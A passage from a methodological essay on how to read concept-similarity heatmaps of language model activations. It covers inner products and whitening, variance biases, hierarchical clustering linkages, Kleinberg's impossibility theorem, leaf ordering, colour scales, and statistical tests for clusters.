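Here γ is the output vector of a randomly chosen word. The result is the same as the ordinary dot product after whitening with the covariance of the whole vocabulary.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" includes a heatmap of 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most of the similarities are close to zero, except in one block for ten verb concepts and another for four pairs of languages. Each concept's vector is the average difference between the vectors of paired words, and taking differences can produce blocks by itself. Let a, b and c be the vectors for "walk", "walks" and "walking", and suppose they are perpendicular and equally long. The differences b − a and c − a still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −a. So where the concepts' word lists overlap, some of the block structure would appear even if the model had learned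 nothing about verbs.

The near-zero cells are also doubtful evidence of concept structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies the same whitening to emotion words and finds the joy words almost perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave similar results, as did random vectors used in place of a trained model's output vectors. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.015 for 4,608 dimensions, so one would expect vectors to be nearly perpendicular by default.

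The criticism weakens claims based on zeros, but whitening can still help reveal meaningful features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on a model's output vectors found no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first. Yao and colleagues treat the dispute as a question of which inner product supports a claim that vectors are perpendicular. In the emotion heatmap, the choice of inner product could determine whether joy and sadness appear opposite or unrelated.

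The causal inner product needs a further adjustment for vectors made from activations because, as in the stretching example, activations shrink where the output vectors grow. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) therefore multiplies activation vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2), instead of the Cov(γ)^(−1/2) used for output vectors. The cosine then equals the correlation between the scores that two activation vectors give to every word in the vocabulary. "Afraid" and "anxious" would be similar if their vectors made the same next words more likely. This gives the cosine a clear meaning in the final layer, but it fits the middle layers poorly, where Hollowell found that emotion vectors did little to promote their own names.

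### A feature the model computes but the heatmap barely shows

A better measure solves only part of the problem, because a network may give very different amounts of variance to features it computes equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. One answer, the easy feature, was a simple linear function of the inputs, and the other, the hard feature, was highly nonlinear. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs.

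Lampinen and colleagues then examined its last layer before the answers, where both questions require the same kind of work, a single linear classification. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activations and the hard feature only about 5 per cent. In a plot of the leading principal components, the inputs clustered clearly by the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible influence. Most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to respond more to the easy one.

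A rough calculation shows what such a split would do to a heatmap. Suppose that all the centred vectors have the same length, that the easy and hard features account for exactly 50 and 5 per cent of the variance, and that the remainder is unrelated from one input to the next. The average cosines would then be:

| | Same hard feature | Different hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Same easy feature** | 0.55 | 0.45 |
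| **Different easy feature** | −0.45 | −0.55 |

The easy feature changes the score by 1 and the hard feature by 0.1. The heatmap would show two strong blocks for the easy feature and, at best, a slight change of shade inside them for the hard one.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Two networks can therefore have very similar tables of similarities without computing the same things.

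Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first end up with more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Making a feature more common in the data also increased its variance.

The rest of the explanation is that a nonlinear feature can have several codes that are not equivalent. Take the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it with one unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both are 1", then subtract the second from the first. It could also use one unit for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1", then add them:

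| Inputs | First code | Second code | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first code represents the two middle inputs identically and the outer two differently, while the second does the reverse. Each code discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one into the other. A network may mix such codes, which spreads the feature's variance over dimensions that do not vary together. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and these multiple codes together explain most of the imbalance.

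They found similar biases in transformers and in image networks, and the biases showed up in cosine similarity as well as in measures based more directly on variance. These experiments do not show whether one concept tree in a large language model gets ten times the variance of another. The easy feature's large share does reflect something real, since the network uses that feature.

Whitening gives a 5 per cent feature the same weight as a 50 per cent one, but it also gives that weight to noise. The toy network's two answers can depend on at most two directions in its last layer, yet a measure that ignored variance would count every direction equally, including those that have no effect on the answers.

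Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, to show how poorly a system's activity could in principle reflect its computation. Each step turns encrypted numbers into new encrypted numbers, and decrypting those gives the result that the same step would have produced on the original data. A system could work through an entire taxonomy this way while its internal states looked meaningless, and a heatmap of those states would reveal nothing. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why real networks tend towards simpler codes. Still, the example shows that a structure used in a computation need not be visible in the similarities.

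### A hierarchy in a small part of the vector

Language models provide a less extreme case. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models. Given a text such as "Tokyo is part of", they estimated a linear map from the model's activation for "Tokyo" to its later activation for "Japan". They inverted a simplified version of this map to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of places. To test whether the directions worked beyond the examples used to fit the maps, they fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

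They scored the directions in two ways. Accuracy is how often the best-matching direction belonged to the item's correct parent. Causality is how often the model came to prefer a different parent after the researchers subtracted the old parent's direction and added the new one's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages over the five domains were:

| Source of the parent's direction | Accuracy | Causality |
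|---|---|---|
| Average of its children's activations | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear map from child to parent | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Averaging the children's activations is the weakest method and the one closest to how a concept heatmap is made. It keeps whatever those activations have in common, while the map picks out what helps the model get from child to parent. Shuffling the parent labels at the same depth cut accuracy to below 0.02 in every model, so the map had learned more than the difference between broad and narrow concepts. Random directions of the same length almost never changed the model's preference.

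The useful information took up fairly few of the activation's dimensions. When the researchers varied the number of directions the inverted map could use, both scores for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at about 150 to 250, out of 4,096 dimensions. This count doesn't measure how much of the variance those directions account for. If they account for little, as the hard feature did in the toy network, the cosine will mostly reflect everything else in the activation.

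The relevant directions also differed by domain. A map fitted on one domain could often identify parents in another, but it rarely changed the model's predictions there. However, the arrangement of vectors within each domain was similar across domains. Sakata and colleagues compared the domains using persistent homology, which records how points join into groups and loops as the distance allowed between them increases. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline of random vectors or ordinary text. A heatmap of places and animals together could show none of this resemblance, because two trees can have the same shape while their vectors point in unrelated directions.

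When the researchers changed only a place's immediate parent, for example by moving the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model sometimes also changed its answers about the wider region and the continent. Llama 3.1 8B moved the continent to the new branch in 63 per cent of the cases where it should have. Averaged over domains and levels, the success rate for such changes was between 30 and 45 per cent, depending on the model.

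The evidence for claim 4 is therefore partial, and it varies a great deal. In Qwen3 14B, the method found the correct parent for organisms 80 per cent of the time but redirected the model's prediction only 12 per cent of the time. The evidence that hierarchical information is present is much stronger. A whole-vector heatmap may show no clear tree even when a suitable linear map could recover that information.

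### A visible group that does little, and a hidden one that matters

Cosine similarity can show a clear group that matters little to the model's computation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the dimensions that dominated their cosines by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions barely changed. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Many of these dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in a text. If such a dimension dominated a concept heatmap, it could produce a clean block of words that tend to open a passage, and a reader might well find a plausible name for the group.

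Even a dimension that carries information may have little to do with predicting the next word. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that, on tightly constrained prompts, the part of the activation that the model reads out for its prediction has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. The model may still use the rest in later layers or to predict later words.

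The opposite error is to overlook an important group because its variance is small. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experiments that alter activations will not necessarily correct this, because researchers usually choose what to alter with the same tools that failed to show the group. Someone who started from the toy network's heatmap would find the easy feature, alter it, see one of the answers change, and have good evidence of a real mechanism, but they would still miss the hard feature. The network's behaviour would reveal the omission, because the network answers a second question correctly and the visible clusters do not predict that answer.

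## How clustering turns similarities into a tree and an ordered picture

Once a researcher has chosen the vectors and the similarity measure, a clustering program builds the dendrogram and uses it to order the rows of the heatmap. The program will build a dendrogram from any table of distances, including distances between random vectors or between points spaced evenly along a line. The existence of a tree is therefore no evidence for claim 3, that the groups nest in a tree. The tree's main branches are also weak evidence for claim 2, that the vectors fall into separate groups. Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Heat Maps and Quilt Plots* warns that hierarchical clustering requires data that fit a tree, while principal component analysis requires less of the data. The clustering program does not check whether the data fit a tree.

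### From distances to joins

The usual method is agglomerative clustering, which built the small tree of afraid, scared, happy and joyful. Every item starts on its own, and the program repeatedly joins the two closest groups and records their distance as the height of the join. For n items this takes n − 1 joins, or 170 for the 171 emotion vectors. While every group has one member, the distances come straight from the table, usually as one minus the cosine. After that the program needs a *linkage*, a rule that turns distances between items into a distance between groups. Four are common. Here d(a, b) is the distance between an item a in group A and an item b in group B, |A| is the number of items in A, and m_A is the average of their vectors:

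- Single linkage takes the closest pair: D(A, B) = min d(a, b)
- Complete linkage takes the most distant pair: D(A, B) = max d(a, b)
- Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs: D(A, B) = Σ d(a, b) / (|A| |B|)
- Ward linkage compares the averages: D(A, B) = ‖m_A − m_B‖² × |A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)

Ward's quantity measures how much a join increases the total squared distance between items and their group's average. Programs often draw the join at a height equal to the square root of twice this increase, so that two single items join at their ordinary distance. The increase equals the squared distance between the two groups' averages multiplied by a size factor, which is 0.5 for two single items and 10 for two groups of 20. Joining large groups can therefore produce a large increase even when their averages are close. As a result, Ward linkage favours groups of similar size but does not require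 them, unlike the method in *Latent Taxonomies*, which can return only balanced trees.

Ward linkage also assumes straight-line distances. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cosine), so a researcher who wants a Ward tree to reflect cosine similarity should first scale all the vectors to length 1.

The tree also depends on the plotting software's default settings, unless the user overrides them. The heatmap function in the statistical language R uses complete linkage by default, while the clustermap function in seaborn, a Python library, uses average linkage. If a researcher passes either function a finished similarity matrix, it treats each row as a new vector and clusters the rows by straight-line distance. Two concepts then join early if they have similar scores with everything else on the list, which is not the same as being similar to each other.

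### A graded scale that comes out as two categories

Imagine that five emotions differ only in arousal and that a model places them along a line, with calm at 0, content at 1.0, alert at 2.1, excited at 3.3 and frantic at 4.6. The distances are:

| | calm | content | alert | excited | frantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| content | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| alert | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
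| excited | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| frantic | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |

This is a graded scale with no categories. The gaps between neighbours grow slowly from 1.0 to 1.3, and none of them stands out.

All four linkages begin by joining calm and content at 1.0. Under single linkage, alert joins next because it is 1.1 from the nearer of the two. Excited follows at 1.2 and frantic at 1.3. The tree is a chain that adds one emotion at a time, with no large branches to name.

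Average linkage differs at the second join. Alert is (2.1 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.6 from calm and content but only 1.2 from excited, so it joins excited. Frantic is (2.5 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.9 from this new pair, and the two pairs are 2.2 apart, so frantic joins alert and excited next. The last join is at the mean of the six remaining distances, 17.0 / 6 = 2.83.

| Linkage | Heights of the four joins | The last two groups to join |
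|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | {calm, content, alert, excited} and {frantic} |
| Complete | 1.0, 1.2, 2.5, 4.6 | {calm, content} and {alert, excited, frantic} |
| Average | 1.0, 1.2, 1.9, 2.83 | {calm, content} and {alert, excited, frantic} |
| Ward | 1.0, 1.2, 2.19, 4.39 | {calm, content} and {alert, excited, frantic} |

Three of the four linkages produce the same two branches, which a reader could easily call "tranquil" and "aroused". But the boundary between them falls in the gap between "content" and "alert", the second smallest in the data. The largest gap, between "excited" and "frantic", lies inside a branch.

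The final joins are tall because the groups are spread out. Complete linkage joins two groups at the distance between their most distant members, so its last join would be at 4.6, the length of the whole scale, wherever the boundary fell. Average linkage is less extreme, but distances from one end of the scale to the other still raise its last join. A long stem above two branches can therefore appear even when there is no gap between the groups.

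The order of the joins matters too, because the program never undoes one. Ward linkage puts alert with excited at the second step, and they stay together from then on. The final two groups have a total squared distance of 3.63 from their averages. Moving alert to the group with calm and content would lower this total to 3.05, so Ward linkage misses the best division into two by the measure it uses to choose joins. K-means, the method used to form the ten emotion groups in Claude, is designed to minimise the same total. It could produce either division here, depending on its two starting centres.

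The tree also discards most of the original distances. Average linkage gives every pair that spans the two branches the same join height of 2.83, although content and alert are 1.1 apart and calm and frantic are 4.6 apart. For any three items in a dendrogram, the two largest of the three pairwise join heights are equal. Distances with this property are *ultrametric*, and a dendrogram can represent only such distances exactly. The distances among calm, content and alert are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1, so they are not ultrametric. Across all ten pairs, the correlation between the original distances and the average-linkage join heights is only 0.61.

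### How a small change can move a branch

A small change in the distances can alter the two apparent categories. Suppose alert, excited and frantic all move 0.2 towards calm, so the gap between content and alert shrinks from 1.1 to 0.9. No distance in the table grows, but average linkage now joins content and alert first, at 0.9, then excited and frantic at 1.3, then calm with content and alert at 1.45. The main branches become {calm, content, alert} and {excited, frantic}, so alert has changed category.

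Complete linkage makes the same switch. Calm and content now join at 1.9 instead of 1.0, although the distance between them hasn't changed. Single linkage barely changes, with joins at 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3.

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, prove that this steadiness always holds for single linkage. The height at which two items meet never changes by more than the largest change in any distance. The other linkages have no such guarantee. For example, if three points lie on a line, each 1 from the next, a version of complete linkage that joins tied groups all at once will join all three at height 1. If an end point then moves outwards even slightly, the last join jumps to a height of more than 2.

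Most programs join one pair at a time, so they have to break ties, often by row order. In the example of three points, that order would determine which neighbour the middle point joined. Carlsson and Mémoli give a set of five points for which complete linkage produces three different trees, depending on the order in which the points are listed.

Exact ties are unlikely among cosines of long vectors, but near-ties are common among synonyms. In Hollowell's Gemma data, "scared" was only slightly closer to "afraid" than "frightened" was, and another set of stories might reverse their order. Such a reversal usually changes only the lowest joins, where it matters little, but in the five-emotion example an early join determined the main branches.

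### Why no method is neutral

It might seem that a better algorithm could avoid these arbitrary results. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, identified a limit on any method that sorts items into a single set of groups. Kleinberg proposed three properties, or axioms, that such a method might be expected to have:

- *Scale invariance:* multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
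- *Richness:* for every possible division of the items into groups, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- *Consistency:* if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

Kleinberg proved that no method has all three properties for two or more items. To see why, suppose one does. By richness, there is a table of distances P for which the method leaves every item on its own, and a table Q for which it puts all the items in one group. Now multiply Q by a number large enough to make every distance in it greater than the matching distance in P.

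By scale invariance, the method must still put all the items in one group. But the enlarged table differs from P only in that items from separate groups are further apart, so by consistency the method must also leave every item on its own, which is a contradiction. Kleinberg's own, more general proof shows that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never return both a division and a finer subdivision of it.

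Any two of the properties are compatible. Kleinberg demonstrated this with single linkage and three different rules for when to stop joining. Applied to the five emotions, with suitable thresholds, the rules give:

| Stop joining when | Groups | Property given up |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups remain | {calm, content, alert, excited}, {frantic} | Richness |
| The next join would exceed 1.15 | {calm, content, alert}, {excited}, {frantic} | Scale invariance |
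| The next join would exceed a quarter of the largest distance | {calm, content, alert}, {excited}, {frantic} | Consistency |

Under the last rule, moving one emotion can change how the others are grouped. If frantic moves from 4.6 to 8, a quarter of the largest distance becomes 2, and excited joins calm, content and alert, even though none of those four has moved.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses a similar rule by default when it draws a dendrogram. It gives a separate colour to each branch that lies entirely below 70 per cent of the height of the highest join. For average linkage on the original five emotions, that threshold is 1.98, just above the join at 1.9, so the two false categories each get a colour. Adding one very unusual concept to the list would raise the highest join, and therefore the threshold, so the two branches could end up sharing one colour.

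Kleinberg's theorem applies whenever someone cuts a dendrogram into named families. It also applies to k-means with k = 10, which returns ten groups whether or not the data contain ten. The theorem does not imply that the data have no real groups, or that all methods are equally good. If groups are compact and far apart, most sensible methods will find them.

It is also debatable whether a good method should be consistent. Suppose a method reasonably treats the five emotions as one continuous group. If they then move to 0.9, 1.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, no distance has grown, so a consistent method must keep all five together. But a gap of 1.1 now separates two clumps whose neighbouring members are 0.1 apart, and a good method should probably split them.

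### A theorem in favour of single linkage

Carlsson and Mémoli avoid the impossibility by asking for a dendrogram instead of a single set of groups. If all the distances double, all the join heights can double too, so the method never has to decide how far apart is far enough to count as separate. Carlsson and Mémoli set three conditions:

- Two items on their own join at a height equal to their distance.
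- No two items join below the smallest distance in the data.
- If distances shrink or stay the same, join heights do too.

They prove that single linkage is the only method that meets all three. The last condition rules out average and complete linkage, since both joined calm and content at a greater height after the emotions moved closer together. In its full form, the condition also covers comparisons between different sets of items, so adding an emotion to the list can never raise the height at which two others join. This property is attractive for concept heatmaps, where the choice of list is often arbitrary.

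Even so, researchers generally prefer average or complete linkage, because single linkage cannot distinguish a long continuum from a compact family. Suppose one set has 100 points in a row, each 1 from the next, so that the ends are 99 apart. In a second set of 100 points, each point is exactly 1 from all the others. Single linkage gives both sets the same tree, with every join at 1. In real data, a few intermediate words can also chain two dense families together, even if almost every other word clearly belongs to one of them.

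Carlsson and Mémoli call it "seemingly paradoxical" that practitioners avoid the method with the best theoretical properties. They conclude that a good method should account for how densely the items are packed. The theorem's conditions do not include this requirement, so it is not a reason to use single linkage for every heatmap.

Single linkage is still a useful check on claim 2, because its final join is tall only if there is a gap in the data. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that as a sample covers a space more finely, the single-linkage tree approaches one that shows only the separate pieces of that space and the gaps between them. If emotions filled one continuous region, adding enough intermediate words would lower every single-linkage join, while average linkage could still show tall branches. A main division that appears under both linkages is therefore better evidence of a gap than one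 that appears only under average linkage.

But the guarantee depends on dense coverage. A list of 171 words is very sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, so some gaps may only reflect missing words. If the division disappears under single linkage, the concepts may form a true continuum, or a few words may bridge two real groups.

### Sixteen pictures of one tree

A dendrogram shows which groups join and at what height, but it does not fully determine the order of the rows, because the two branches at each join can swap sides without changing the tree. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 joins, so it allows 2^(n−1) orders, which is 16 for five emotions and about 1.5 × 10^51 for 171.

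The choice of order can create or remove the appearance of blocks. The average-linkage tree for the five emotions allows the order calm, content, alert, excited, frantic. The cells beside the diagonal then show distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the colour fades gradually away from the diagonal. The same tree also allows the order content, calm, frantic, alert, excited, which gives distances of 1.0, 4.6, 2.5 and 1.2. Calm and frantic, the two ends of the scale, are now next to each other, and the sharp border between them would make the two categories much more convincing to someone who saw only this picture.

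The cells where two blocks meet are therefore worth inspecting. In the first picture, content and alert are in different branches, but their cell has a stronger colour than the cell for alert and frantic, which share a branch. This suggests that the boundary came from the clustering and not from a gap in the data.

People reordered tables to find patterns long before computers could cluster them. Wilkinson and Friendly describe how Flinders Petrie rearranged a table of archaeological finds in 1899 to recover their order in time. In 1909 Jan Czekanowski shaded a reordered table to show blocks along its diagonal. Robert Ling's 1973 program made darker cells by printing characters on top of one another. The modern layout, with a table of data and trees along both margins, first appeared in print in a 1994 software manual by Wilkinson. The same coloured table can be used to look for a sequence,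 as Petrie did, or for groups, as later users often do.

Eisen and colleagues thought finding the best order for a large tree was impractical, so their software ordered genes by their average activity instead. *Fast optimal leaf ordering for hierarchical clustering* (Bar-Joseph, Gifford and Jaakkola, 2001) presented the first practical solution. It defined the best order as the one, among those the tree allows, with the largest total similarity between neighbouring rows.

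Their algorithm starts with the smallest branches. For each branch, and each pair of leaves that could stand at its two ends, it stores the best total it can achieve. To combine a left branch that begins with u and a right branch that ends with w, it looks for the best pair of leaves, m and k, to meet in the middle:

best(u, w) = max over m and k of [ best(u, m) + similarity(m, k) + best(k, w) ]

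The algorithm reuses the stored totals, so it finds the best order without trying all 2^(n−1) possible orders. The basic version took seven hours for 1,500 random items on an ordinary computer of the time. Shortcuts that do not affect the answer cut this to seven minutes.

Better ordering can reveal real structure. In data on genes whose activity rises and falls with the cell cycle, Bar-Joseph and colleagues found that it put the clusters in the correct time order. For the five emotions, it would recover the original scale and so show that the boundary is false.

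But the method also produces smooth patterns from noise, so strong colours along the diagonal are partly the result of the algorithm placing similar items next to each other. Bar-Joseph and colleagues generated 1,500 rows of 60 random numbers each, clustered them by average linkage and compared the tree's initial leaf order with the best one. Reordering raised the total similarity between neighbours by about 20 per cent on average, on top of whatever the clustering had contributed.

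Researchers can also order the rows without a tree. In a test reported by Wilkinson and Friendly, Wilkinson made artificial tables with five known structures, including separate blocks, a ring and steadily fading similarity. He shuffled the rows and columns, then tried several methods of restoring the original order. Singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis, worked best for all five structures. Wilkinson and Friendly suggest using cluster methods only where a cluster model suits the data. Sorting the emotion vectors by their first principal component would arrange the words roughly from unpleasant to pleasant and make it easier to see whether the families blend into one another.

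### What the colours emphasise

The colour scale can change how a heatmap looks even when the numbers and the order are fixed. For example, two groups of concepts might have cosines of 0.90 within each group and 0.80 between them. On a scale from −1 to 1, these values sit 95 and 90 per cent of the way up, so the whole table looks red. On a scale from 0.80 to 0.90, they take the two extreme colours, and the table shows two distinct blocks.

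Narrow colour limits can be reasonable, because small differences may be meaningful when the vectors all point in similar directions. But they can also give noise strong colours. Some software can set the limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the table. In a 171-by-171 heatmap, the diagonal makes up only 0.6 per cent of the cells, so its values of 1 would have little effect on these limits. For random vectors of 4,608 numbers, the limits would be about −0.03 and 0.03. The heatmap would be full of strong reds and blues, and clustering would then gather some of the reds near the diagonal.

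The color scale's limits can also hide structure. If every cosine above 0.5 gets the darkest red, a loose family with cosines of 0.55 looks as tight as a set of near-synonyms at 0.98, and any smaller groups inside a dark red block disappear.

The midpoint of the colour scale also matters. Many heatmaps use white for the middle value, red above it and blue below. If a table's cosines run from 0.6 to 1 and the researcher sets white at 0.8, two concepts with a cosine of 0.7 will appear blue. A reader used to centred emotion heatmaps might take them for opposites, although their vectors point in broadly the same direction. A colour bar lets careful readers correct that first impression.

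### Picking the real heatmap out of a line-up

People easily see patterns in random data. In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) show nine bar charts drawn from the same flat distribution, labelled as the accuracy of 500 participants on nine tasks. One chart seems to peak at around 70 per cent, and another seems to have unusually few people between 20 and 30 per cent. Wickham and colleagues recommend that analysts practise on such plots before they look at real data, an exercise they name after the Rorschach inkblot test.

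They also describe a formal test modelled on a police line-up. The researcher generates 19 decoy data sets from a *null model*, a specified way of producing data without the structure in question. The researcher then places the real plot at random among the decoy plots, and a viewer who has never seen the data tries to pick out the one that looks different. If the real data also came from the null model, the viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, which matches the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

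Using several viewers makes the test stronger. If five viewers each had an independent 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot by luck, the probability that at least three would pick it would be about 0.001. The true probability is somewhat higher, because all the viewers see the same 20 plots and may notice the same accidental pattern. If nobody picks the real plot, the data may still have structure that the plot displays badly.

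A line-up also avoids a circular argument that often follows clustering. A researcher who finds two branches may run a standard statistical test to confirm that they differ, but the program chose the branches to be far apart. In the five-emotion example, every member of one branch is lower on the scale than every member of the other, as would be true if the line were divided at any other point. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) call this kind of after-the-fact confirmation a fallacy. In a line-up, viewers examine the decoys as freely as the real plot, so nobody has to specify in advance which pattern would count as a discovery.

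For a concept heatmap, each decoy has to go through the same steps as the real vectors, including centring, clustering, leaf ordering and the choice of colour limits. Otherwise the viewer might spot a difference in processing. The plots also need to be unlabelled, because anyone who saw "fear" next to "anxiety" would recognise the real heatmap.

The choice of null model determines which claim the line-up tests. A researcher could shuffle the values in each dimension among the concepts, much as Eisen and colleagues scrambled their gene data. The real emotion heatmap would probably stand out from these decoys, but only because related emotions have similar vectors, which is claim 1. Testing claim 2 requires decoys with graded similarities and no separate groups, such as random vectors drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. These decoys would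 keep broad axes such as valence and arousal, and clustering would still divide the vectors into branches. For claim 3, the decoys should contain separate groups that are all equally far apart, so that any larger branches in their trees come from chance and the linkage.

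## Testing for groups and for a tree

A line-up relies on a viewer's judgment, but researchers can also compute a number, such as the height of the top join, and compare it with the same number from simulated data. They need separate tests for whether the vectors form groups, whether the groups survive small changes in the data, and whether they nest in a tree, because a set of vectors can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the five emotions on the arousal line don't form groups, yet one common resampling method produces the same two branches every time.

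### Scoring a division into groups

The most common score is the *silhouette*. For an item i, it is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

where a(i) is the average distance from i to the other members of its own group, and b(i) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for an item deep inside a compact, isolated group, near 0 for an item between two groups, and negative for an item that is closer on average to another group. An item alone in its group scores 0 by convention. For the two branches that average linkage gave the five emotions, the scores are:

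| | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.70 |
| content | 1.00 | 2.33 | 0.57 |
| alert | 1.85 | 1.60 | −0.14 |
| excited | 1.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| frantic | 1.90 | 4.10 | 0.54 |

The negative score correctly marks "alert" as misplaced, and moving it to the other branch raises the average from 0.45 to 0.49. A common rule of thumb treats an average above 0.25 as weak evidence of groups, above 0.5 as reasonable and above 0.7 as strong. But a long row of evenly spaced points, cut in half, averages about 0.63, which counts as reasonable evidence of two groups even though the row has no gap. The silhouette also requires at least two groups, so it cannot show that a single group would fit better.

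A low average is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from a bad division or from data that allow no good one. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (Sträng and Dinh, 2025) calculates a ceiling for each data set. It scores each item under the division that suits that item best, with its nearest neighbours in its own group and everything else in the other, and averages the scores. No real division can have a higher average. The ceiling for the five emotions is 0.61, so 0.49 is fairly close to the best possible score. A null model is still needed, though, because even the evenly spaced row must have a ceiling of at least 0.63.

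Sträng and Dinh also warn that silhouettes can mislead when groups differ a lot in diameter. Claude's ten emotion groups likely do, since Fear and Overwhelm has 41 words, from "afraid" to "amazed", and Playful Amusement has two. Averaging the scores within each group before averaging across groups is a partial remedy, because small groups then count as much as large ones.

The *gap statistic* of Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, can return the answer that there is only one group. It starts from W_k, the total squared distance between the items and their groups' averages when there are k groups. More groups normally mean a smaller W_k, even in data without any real groups, so the statistic compares the real total with totals from reference data:

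Gap(k) = average of log W_k over the reference sets − log W_k for the real data

The usual reference sets contain points scattered evenly through a box about as wide as the real data. The researcher chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s, where s allows for random variation between the reference sets. In the five-emotion example, dividing the line in two reduces W from 13.26 to 3.63, or 27 per cent of its original value. Cutting an evenly filled line in half reduces W to 25 per cent, so the two branches are no tighter than expected without groups.

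Software defaults can make studies harder to compare. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the standard R function by default uses plain distances instead of the squared ones Tibshirani and colleagues proposed, and a different rule for choosing k.

The gap statistic also has trouble with groups of very unequal size, which occur in the kind of data that concept heatmaps use. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, generated two round clouds with centres five standard deviations apart. The statistic found both clouds only when the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. The largest emotion group has about twenty times as many words as the smallest.

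In another experiment, each data set had one widely scattered group and one narrow group, with 50 points in each. With two dimensions, the statistic indicated two groups. With 100 dimensions, the gap kept growing as the number of groups, k, increased, so the rule never selected a value. Mohajer and colleagues explain that distances between scattered points become nearly equal in many dimensions. Each further split then lowers the real and reference totals by the same amount, but the real total is smaller, so the difference between their logarithms keeps growing. Leaving out the logarithm solved this problem but made the statistic worse at handling overlapping groups and groups of unequal size.

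### Testing each join against a single cloud

A single score for the whole data set does not show which branches of a dendrogram to take seriously. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014) test the joins one at a time in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*. Their null hypothesis for each join is that all the items below it come from a single Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that is densest in the middle and may be longer in some directions than others.

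The procedure estimates the shape of that cloud from the items, draws perhaps 1,000 artificial data sets from it, and clusters each with the same linkage. It then compares the real join with the top joins of the artificial trees. One measure of strength is the height of the join. The other is a cluster index,

CI = (SS₁ + SS₂) / TSS

where SS₁ and SS₂ are the squared distances of the items from the averages of their own branches, added up within each branch, and TSS is the same sum measured from the overall average. A smaller index means tighter branches. The p-value is the share of artificial trees whose top join is at least as strong as the real one.

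A tree of 171 words has 170 joins, and testing them all at the 5 per cent level would produce false alarms. Kimes and colleagues therefore start at the top and test a join only if the one above it was significant. They also make the threshold stricter for smaller branches:

threshold = 0.05 × (items in the branch − 1) / (items in the tree − 1)

For a branch of 41 words out of 171, this is about 0.012. They did not test branches with fewer than ten items in their simulations, because so few points give a poor estimate of the cloud. Many families of near-synonyms would be too small to test.

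In a set of 300 tumours, 100 from each of three cancers, Ward linkage separated the three types with only nine tumours out of place. When the method was applied to this tree, the top two joins were significant but the joins that divided each type further were not, so the test gave no support for reading the tree below the three types.

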